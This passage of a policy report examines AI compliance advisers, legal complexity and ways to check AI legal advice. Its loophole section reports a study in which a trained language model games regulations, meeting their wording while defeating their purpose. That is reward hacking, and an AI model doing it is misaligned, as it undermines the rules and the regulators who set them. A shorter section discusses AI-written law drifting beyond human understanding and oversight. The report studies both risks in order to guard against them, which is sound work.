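Voters still object to complex taxes. Of the 796 American taxpayers whom Benzarti and Wallossek surveyed, 85 per cent filed their own returns, with or without software. Almost all of them wanted simpler taxes, and 46 per cent chose the most extreme answer. Those who filed for themselves spent an average of 4.4 hours on it, including 2.2 hours using the software, so tax software had not eliminated the work.

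But these taxpayers had wanted something simpler for years without getting it. Many weren't willing to pay anything for it, and those who would pay offered an average of $130 a year. A general dislike of complexity may have little influence against a small group that wants a particular exemption. If AI reduced the 4.4 hours to ten minutes, that dislike might also fade.

AI could also help legislators simplify rules. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that it could draft and analyse many more versions of a rule than officials can, so officials could choose the simplest one that works. It could also search existing law for duplicate duties and conflicting definitions.

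Whether legislators would use AI this way depends on what they want. Since 1998, Congress has required an official analysis of how complex proposed tax laws would be, and Zelenak thinks this has had little or no effect. Some phase-outs were useful to Congress because people didn't understand them. A better drafting tool wouldn't help legislators who prefer a hidden tax rise to an open one, although it could help journalists and opponents expose the hidden rise.

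Some duties will stay expensive because they deliberately require people. Ohm mentions rules that require a board's scrutiny, an oversight committee's review or consultation with the public. Colorado's requirement that a trained person reconsider a rejected applicant is another example. Firms would still have a reason to resist too many such duties, and the people involved would have a reason to ask for rules they can understand. This protection against complexity is limited, because a board can approve an AI-written paper without reading it closely.

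Walker (2022), in *Tax Complexity and Technology*, answers Zelenak differently, arguing that planning software can give people "functional transparency", the ability to see how a decision would affect their taxes without understanding the code. The couple in Zelenak's example could ask how much of another $1,000 they would keep and learn that it is $700. Walker wants governments to provide or subsidise such software for people on lower incomes.

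An AI compliance adviser could do the same for the furniture maker by showing which duties would apply if the firm hired ten more people. This would remove much of the practical harm of a black box, but it wouldn't help the firm notice a wrong answer. A tool that explained every rule convincingly might also make voters worry less about how complicated the rules had become.

### Could law drift beyond human understanding?

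*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a more extreme version of the feedback argument. It suggests that AI could come to draft and interpret legislation and even decide cases, which risks making the legal system "increasingly alien". If the law became far more complex as a result, people might find it much harder to deal with directly. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020) quotes an older prediction that a perfected legal system would be "beyond the complete understanding of any person".

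One reply is that no one person can understand all of the law even now. Reading the 21 million words of American federal statutes at 250 words a minute would take about 35 working weeks. People cope because specialists understand each part and can explain it to a client or dispute it in court. AI could extend this help to people who can't afford a specialist. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that AI could make laws more consistent, which would arguably strengthen the rule of law.

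This reply holds only while some people understand each part. *Superintelligence and Law* also considers AI systems whose legal reasoning nobody else can follow. If such systems wrote a rule, the only explanation of it might come from similar systems, and no specialist could tell whether that explanation was right. The 4.0 million Americans who owed the AMT in 2006 were in a much better position, because a tax lawyer could have recalculated their tax by hand.

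Drift of this kind is a possibility rather than an evidence-based forecast, and legislatures could prevent it. They could, for example, test a draft rule on a sample of the people who would have to follow it, much as Colliard and Georg gave artificial banking rules to students, and rewrite it if too many got the wrong result. Ohm similarly wants regulation to remain "human-scale". But testing drafts would slow legislation down, and its benefits would be least obvious when the AI systems seemed to be working well.

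### Cheaper loopholes

AI could also make rules more complex by helping firms avoid them. A loophole lets a firm obey the words of a rule while defeating its purpose, and finding one has usually required expensive lawyers. If AI finds loopholes cheaply, legislators may have to close them with more and more exceptions.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this in 72 simulated settings. For 32 of them, they took real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, including American rules on insider trading, and removed the corrections. A fairly small language model read the rules and how outcomes would be scored, then proposed strategies, without being told to look for loopholes. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever scored well. Whenever a strategy exploited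 a loophole, they added a rule that closed it and let the model try again.

The trained model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the loopholes that the authorities had closed. The same model without the extra training found 53.75 per cent with the same number of attempts. Most of the ability was therefore present before the extra training, and a firm might need only an ordinary model and repeated attempts. When the loopholes were closed, the model found subtler ones as training continued.

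These results show that the mechanism is possible, not that it has damaged any real regulation. A language model generated the outcome of each strategy, whereas a real firm would face judges, journalists and customers. The model that found the loopholes may also have been exposed to some of the historical ones in its original training. The study included 40 settings with planted loopholes, 20 of them in invented worlds, partly to test whether the behaviour went beyond known cases. The model found loopholes in these settings too.

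Regulators could use the same method before a rule takes effect. Liu and colleagues suggest treating what it finds as a warning of where rules are weak. A regulator that found most of the loopholes in a draft could fix them all at once, sparing firms years of amendments. But once the rule is published, the regulator has to wait for the next chance to change it, while firms can keep searching for loopholes with newer models.

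The way legislators close a loophole also affects everyone who never used it. Each specific correction adds a rule, and Colliard and Georg's students made mistakes because of the number of rules. A broad principle, such as judging a transaction by its purpose, could replace many corrections and would be harder to evade. However, Ohm expects ambiguous rules to be hard to automate. The furniture maker would then have fewer rules to follow but might need a lawyer to interpret them.

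## What checks make reliance safer?

A firm that wants to rely on an AI compliance adviser can test it, compare it with a second adviser, replace part of it with a program that people can read, or have experts review some of its answers. These checks catch different mistakes, and the most thorough ones cost more than a small firm can afford alone.

### Testing on known answers

The most direct check is to ask the adviser questions that lawyers have already answered, and count its mistakes. Suppose a bank picks 299 questions at random from those its staff asked last year, pays lawyers to answer them, and finds that the adviser gets every one right. If the adviser's error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a result would be

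0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495,

or just under 5 per cent. With 298 questions, it would be just over 5 per cent. The bank therefore needs 299 correct answers and no wrong ones to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Looser claims are much cheaper to establish, as the table shows for lawyers who charge an invented $200 per answer.

| Error rate to rule out | Correct answers needed, with no errors | Cost of the lawyers' answers |
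|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $5,800 |
| 5% | 59 | $11,800 |
| 1% | 299 | $59,800 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $599,000 |

A good adviser can easily fail the test. One that is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time has only a 22 per cent chance of getting all 299 questions right. A bank that wants to allow one mistake should plan for 473 questions from the start.

Ready-made tests are cheaper but provide weaker evidence. Virgolin and colleagues have released their AI Act test, so any firm can run it on an AI adviser. Even a perfect score on its 110 questions would only rule out an error rate above 2.7 per cent, and no system came close to a perfect score. The test's organisers wrote the questions themselves instead of sampling what firms ask, and vendors can now train their systems on those questions.

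The format of the test questions also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,042 questions without internet access. The best model got 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. The written score measures agreement with an expert's answer, not the share of answers that were right, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The models ranked in almost the same order on both formats, so a firm could use a multiple-choice test to choose between them, but it shouldn't treat the score as a measure of how accurate their advice will be.

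To save money, a firm might have another model grade the answers. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated systems less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A judge that would make the same mistake marks it as correct. The judge in the AI Act challenge did better in a small human check, probably because it graded against criteria that people had written. The firm can therefore automate the grading, but people still need to write the answers that the judge grades against.

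A test result applies only to the adviser and the law at the time of the test. If the vendor replaces the model, the new one may get different questions wrong, so the firm needs to run the whole test again. Williams adds that a model's performance can change even while its name stays the same. If the law changes, an unchanged adviser may repeat an answer that used to be right, and the firm's own list of answers may also be out of date. Retesting costs less than the first test because lawyers only need to rewrite the answers that a legal change affects. But the firm must hide the questions from the vendor, which could otherwise correct the model's answers to them and leave similar errors in place.

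The test should also include questions that leave out an important fact, and the adviser should pass them only if it asks for that fact. Otherwise, an adviser could get a perfect score and still never ask the office manager in Denver where her employees work.

Testing can continue after the firm starts using the adviser, through random samples of its real answers. The office manager asks about 20 questions a year, so she would need about 15 years to collect 299 answers. A vendor with 1,000 customers like her would have about 20,000 answers a year. Checking 299 of them at $200 each would cost about $60 per customer, though customers would have to agree to let reviewers see their questions. The sample has to be drawn at random from all the answers, not only from those that customers complain about.

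Sampling also allows a more thorough review. Reviewers can repeat the research for a few hundred answers to look for omissions, but doing so for 20,000 would be far too expensive.

### Second opinions

Asking a second adviser costs very little, but it helps less than it seems to. Suppose two advisers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of questions. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, and each has an error rate of p, the chance that both are wrong is

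p² + ρp(1 − p).

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |

Two advisers that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must agree. When more answers are possible, they may disagree, which warns the user that something is wrong. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average. At that rate, the two advisers would agree on 33 of the 55 shared errors and disagree on the other 22. On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At that rate, the advisers would agree on about 48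 of the 55.

Even correlated advisers are useful for deciding which answers to send to a lawyer. In the right-hand column, the advisers disagree on 90 questions, and the first adviser is wrong on half of them. If the lawyer is always right, reviewing those 90 answers would catch 45 of the first adviser's 100 errors. Reviewing 90 answers at random would catch about nine.

A majority vote among many advisers is a poor way to use this information. Manrique and colleagues found that a vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, worse than the best model alone, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. They blame correlated errors. The vote also included several weak models, one of which was right only 57.7 per cent of the time, so a vote among the best few might have done better. Calling a lawyer whenever any of the 15 disagreed would not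 help either, because at least 205 of the 305 questions would need one.

Nobody seems to have measured how correlated commercial compliance advisers' errors are, so the 0.5 is only an illustration. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares its models with human forecasters, whose errors are typically much less correlated, at 0.1 to 0.3. Correlations between numerical forecasts don't translate directly into shared legal mistakes, but they suggest that a person gives a more independent second opinion than another model does.

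The choice of second model matters a lot. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* reports results for four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1 and 46.5 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Buying the second model from a different company may not be enough. In the Colombian test, models of similar ability tended to answer alike, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resembled Google's Gemini more than it resembled Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet. A firm that has questions with known answers can put them to both models and count the mistakes they share.

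A second adviser can't correct for facts the user leaves out. If the office manager doesn't mention the employee in Chicago, both advisers may tell her that only Colorado law applies, and their agreement would make her more confident.

### Rules as code

"Rules as code" means writing a rule as a program that people can inspect. Part of Colorado's hiring law might look like this:

If the decision is made on or after 1 January 2027 and the tool's output materially influenced the rejection, the explanation is due within 30 days of the rejection.

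A program that encodes a rule gives the same answer every time it receives the same facts, and a reader can see every condition. This would have helped with the AI Act question about logs, where most systems overlooked that the duty applies only to high-risk uses. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) proposes having language models write such programs using a template that separates three questions: whether the rule applies, whether the firm complied, and what the legal consequences are. One component writes the code and another verifies it. If both rely on similar models, they could misread the law in the same way, so a person should still inspect the result.

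Governments have used the method for several years. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that in 2020 New South Wales, Australia, translated its Community Gaming Regulation into code, and that the state's consumer agency built a compliance tool on that code. The paper also mentions projects in New Zealand, Denmark and France.

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) provides better evidence of accuracy. Bae wrote a program to decide whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise on a given date, a status that brings tax, financing and procurement benefits. The rules depend on revenue, assets and independence from larger companies, and are spread over a statute, a decree, its annexes and its addenda. Bae compared the program's results with 10,901 statements that listed companies had made about their own status in annual reports.

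The program agreed with 83 to 86 per cent of the statements until Bae added one transitional clause, which raised agreement to 89 to 90 per cent. When Korea changed its size limits in 2015, the clause let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. The clause is in the addenda, not the main text, so even a careful programmer could easily leave it out.

Some companies may have described their status wrongly, so the remaining 10 per cent is not the program's error rate. The way the omission showed up is the most useful result, because a test written by someone who had also overlooked the clause would have given the incomplete program full marks. Bae therefore argues for grading such programs against records that the programs' authors didn't create. The same principle applies equally to tests of AI advisers.

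Programs do well on tax calculations because most of the terms are numbers. Bae notes that Mlang, a program that runs French tax rules, passed all 476 usable tests that the tax administration's lawyers wrote for 2018.

Open-ended terms are much harder to code. Colorado requires employers to offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A programmer could replace this with "if the review costs less than $500", which would be easy to apply, but the legislature never chose that limit. The program could instead ask the user whether a review is commercially reasonable. That would respect the law, but the office manager would still have to answer the question herself. "Materially influenced" in the example above has the same problem.

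Experts also disagree about what to code. Bae cites an experiment in which legally trained people turned parts of Australia's copyright law into code and produced different versions unless they had first agreed on the key terms. The way a rule is applied can also change over time. German hospitals may perform certain operations only if they expect to do a minimum number of them, but insurers can challenge a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were still allowed to perform the operations rose from 34 to 64 per cent. A program that had learned from the early decisions what counts as a substantial doubt could easily have been wrong about the later ones.

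Rules as code also becomes harder to check as the number of rules grows. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research showing that decision trees grow very quickly as exceptions to exceptions accumulate, and that people have to audit large sets of rules by hand. Ten yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations of facts. Rules as code therefore suits deadlines, thresholds and fixed lists better than it suits a whole employment law.

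### Expert review where mistakes are hard to undo

Experts should spend their time on answers that could do serious harm and on irreversible actions. If the furniture maker sends applicants a notice the law doesn't require, it can stop the next day, but if it deletes records it had to keep for three years, it may never get them back. A monthly review would be enough for the notice but too late for the records. The company could therefore let an AI agent publish routine notices but require a qualified person's approval before the agent deletes anything.

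People who don't know the law often can't tell which mistakes would be serious, so a simpler rule is to have an expert review every answer that says a duty does not apply. A firm that wrongly believes it has a duty may notice the mistake when it tries to comply, but a firm that wrongly believes it has none doesn't get that chance. The expert should start from the firm's facts, not the adviser's memo, to catch any law the adviser missed.

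The case for reviewing answers this way rests on reasoning about costs, not on trials in compliance departments. Such reviews also have a weakness. Marino and Lane emphasise, writing about AI systems, that an expert's assessment can go out of date as soon as it is finished, and the same applies to firms. A lawyer might correctly conclude in January that only Colorado law applies, but that could change if the firm hires someone in Chicago in February.

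A simple program that checks the payroll for the first employee in a new state would have alerted the office manager to the employee in Illinois without interpreting any law. Such checks are cheap, run continuously, and are easy for people to inspect, so they are among the best uses of automation in a small firm.

Review also requires people who can still do the work without AI. A large compliance department could have its staff answer one question in 20 before they see the AI adviser's answer. With 500 questions a year and three hours per question, this would take 75 hours a year. It should keep staff in practice so that they could take over if the adviser failed, though this benefit is unproven. The department would also get a rough measure of the adviser's accuracy, but 25 correct answers in a row only rule out an error rate above about 11 per cent. A firm that never employed a specialist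 has no such skill to preserve, and needs a lawyer or accountant it can call.

### Assurance that the vendor does not control

An independent assessor can check things a customer can't, such as whether the vendor removes repealed laws from its library and whether the adviser asks about missing facts. But a vendor that chooses its own assessor can avoid strict ones. Customers, an industry association or a regulator should therefore choose the assessor, and the assessor should choose which answers to examine.

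The AI Act challenge shows how much a voluntary test can leave out. Entrants could ask for anonymity after seeing their results, and only the two with the lowest overall scores did, so buyers can't tell which products to avoid. Virgolin and colleagues didn't examine whether the passages each system retrieved supported its answers, because they feared that asking for them would discourage companies from entering. An assessor with a contractual right to see the passages could tell whether a mistake came from the library or the model.

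There is little direct evidence on how much independent assurance improves AI compliance advice. The accusations against Delve show why the assessor's independence matters, but they remain disputed. Even good assurance can't establish that a particular answer is right.

### What regulators expected in 2026

Financial regulators in Britain and Singapore set out their expectations for AI in October 2026. Both sets of expectations cover AI compliance advisers when financial firms use them, though neither was written specifically for such advisers.

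On 19 October, Britain's FCA published examples of good and poor practice. It proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones in proportion to their size and use of AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The examples cover tools that firms buy as well as those they build, and tools that staff use to support decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Good practice includes continuous monitoring, oversight by trained people and a clear way to report problems. The FCA criticised firms that had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, or that started using AI before deciding who was responsible for it.

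The FCA also expects firms to stress-test their systems, keep a fallback and understand how far they depend on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). In August the regulator had released its rulebook in a form that software can read directly. This could help AI advisers avoid outdated rules, though the release contains the text of the rules rather than programs that apply them.

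Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) suggests that a firm may be able to treat its AI use as fairly low-risk if the AI has little autonomy and people are closely involved. A firm could easily misuse this by claiming close involvement when an employee approves every answer without checking it. The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful and not a "box-ticking exercise".

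The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on 7 October that cover all financial institutions and all types of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence risk management* records that the expectations for oversight and risk management apply from 7 October 2027. Those for controls over each system, including testing and staff capabilities, apply a year later.

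Financial firms in Singapore will have to keep an inventory of the AI they use, assess the risks and apply stricter controls to riskier uses. Basic policies are enough for tasks such as proofreading emails, where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). A firm that can't reduce the risks of a supplier's AI to an acceptable level should consider limiting, suspending or replacing it, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

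A November draft from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) proposed judging risk by impact, complexity and reliance. Including reliance makes sense because the same AI adviser is more dangerous in a firm where nobody checks its answers.

Both regulators hold a firm responsible for AI it buys from others and let the firm decide how much checking is proportionate. This flexibility suits a large bank with its own testers better than a small firm with no evidence about its adviser's accuracy. Regulators could provide some of that evidence by testing advisers on questions about their own rules. They would have to keep many of the questions secret so that vendors couldn't train on them.

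### What could a small firm afford?

The furniture maker can't afford the 299-question test, which would cost $59,800, nearly twice the roughly $32,000 an average firm of its size might spend on compliance staff in a year. But the firm could afford several weaker checks. Their costs in the table are based on invented figures, with staff time at $30 an hour.

| Check | First-year cost | What it would probably catch | What it could miss |
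|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer helps write a standard list of facts to give the adviser | $1,000 | The employee in Chicago, and the manager's habit of interviewing from the top of the ranking | A change in the facts next month |
| The office manager asks ten questions that the lawyer has answered, which takes four hours | $120 | An adviser that still applies the repealed exemption for small firms | Less common errors |
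| She puts her 20 questions a year to a second adviser | $240 | Errors that only one adviser makes | An outdated law that both advisers use |
| The lawyer reviews three answers that say a duty doesn't apply | $600 | A law that the adviser overlooked | Errors in the other 17 answers |
| A calendar rule warns of the 30-day deadline | Almost nothing | Late explanations | Whether the ranking materially influenced the rejection |

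The total is $1,960, compared with $4,000 for a lawyer to review all 20 answers. At the 11 per cent error rate of the best systems in the AI Act challenge, about 2.2 of the 20 answers would be wrong. Checks that caught half of those would save the firm money if the average wrong answer would have cost it more than about $1,800. Much of the first year's cost would not recur.

The list of facts is probably the check most worth the effort, because it helps with every later question and corrects the omission that the other checks are worst at finding. The ten-question test is much weaker, because ten correct answers only rule out an error rate above 26 per cent. The office manager should treat a failure as a good reason to reject the adviser, but a pass as only slight reassurance.

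She could get much better evidence by sharing the cost. If 1,000 small firms paid an industry association $60 each, it could run the 299-question test, choose the lawyers itself and publish every result. When the vendor changed the model, the association could reuse the lawyers' answers, so if grading cost $20 per answer, each new test would add about $6 per firm. But the test would measure the adviser's accuracy on the typical mix of members' questions, so a firm in an unusual situation, such as a Colorado firm with a single employee in Illinois, would still have good reason to pay a lawyer for an hour.
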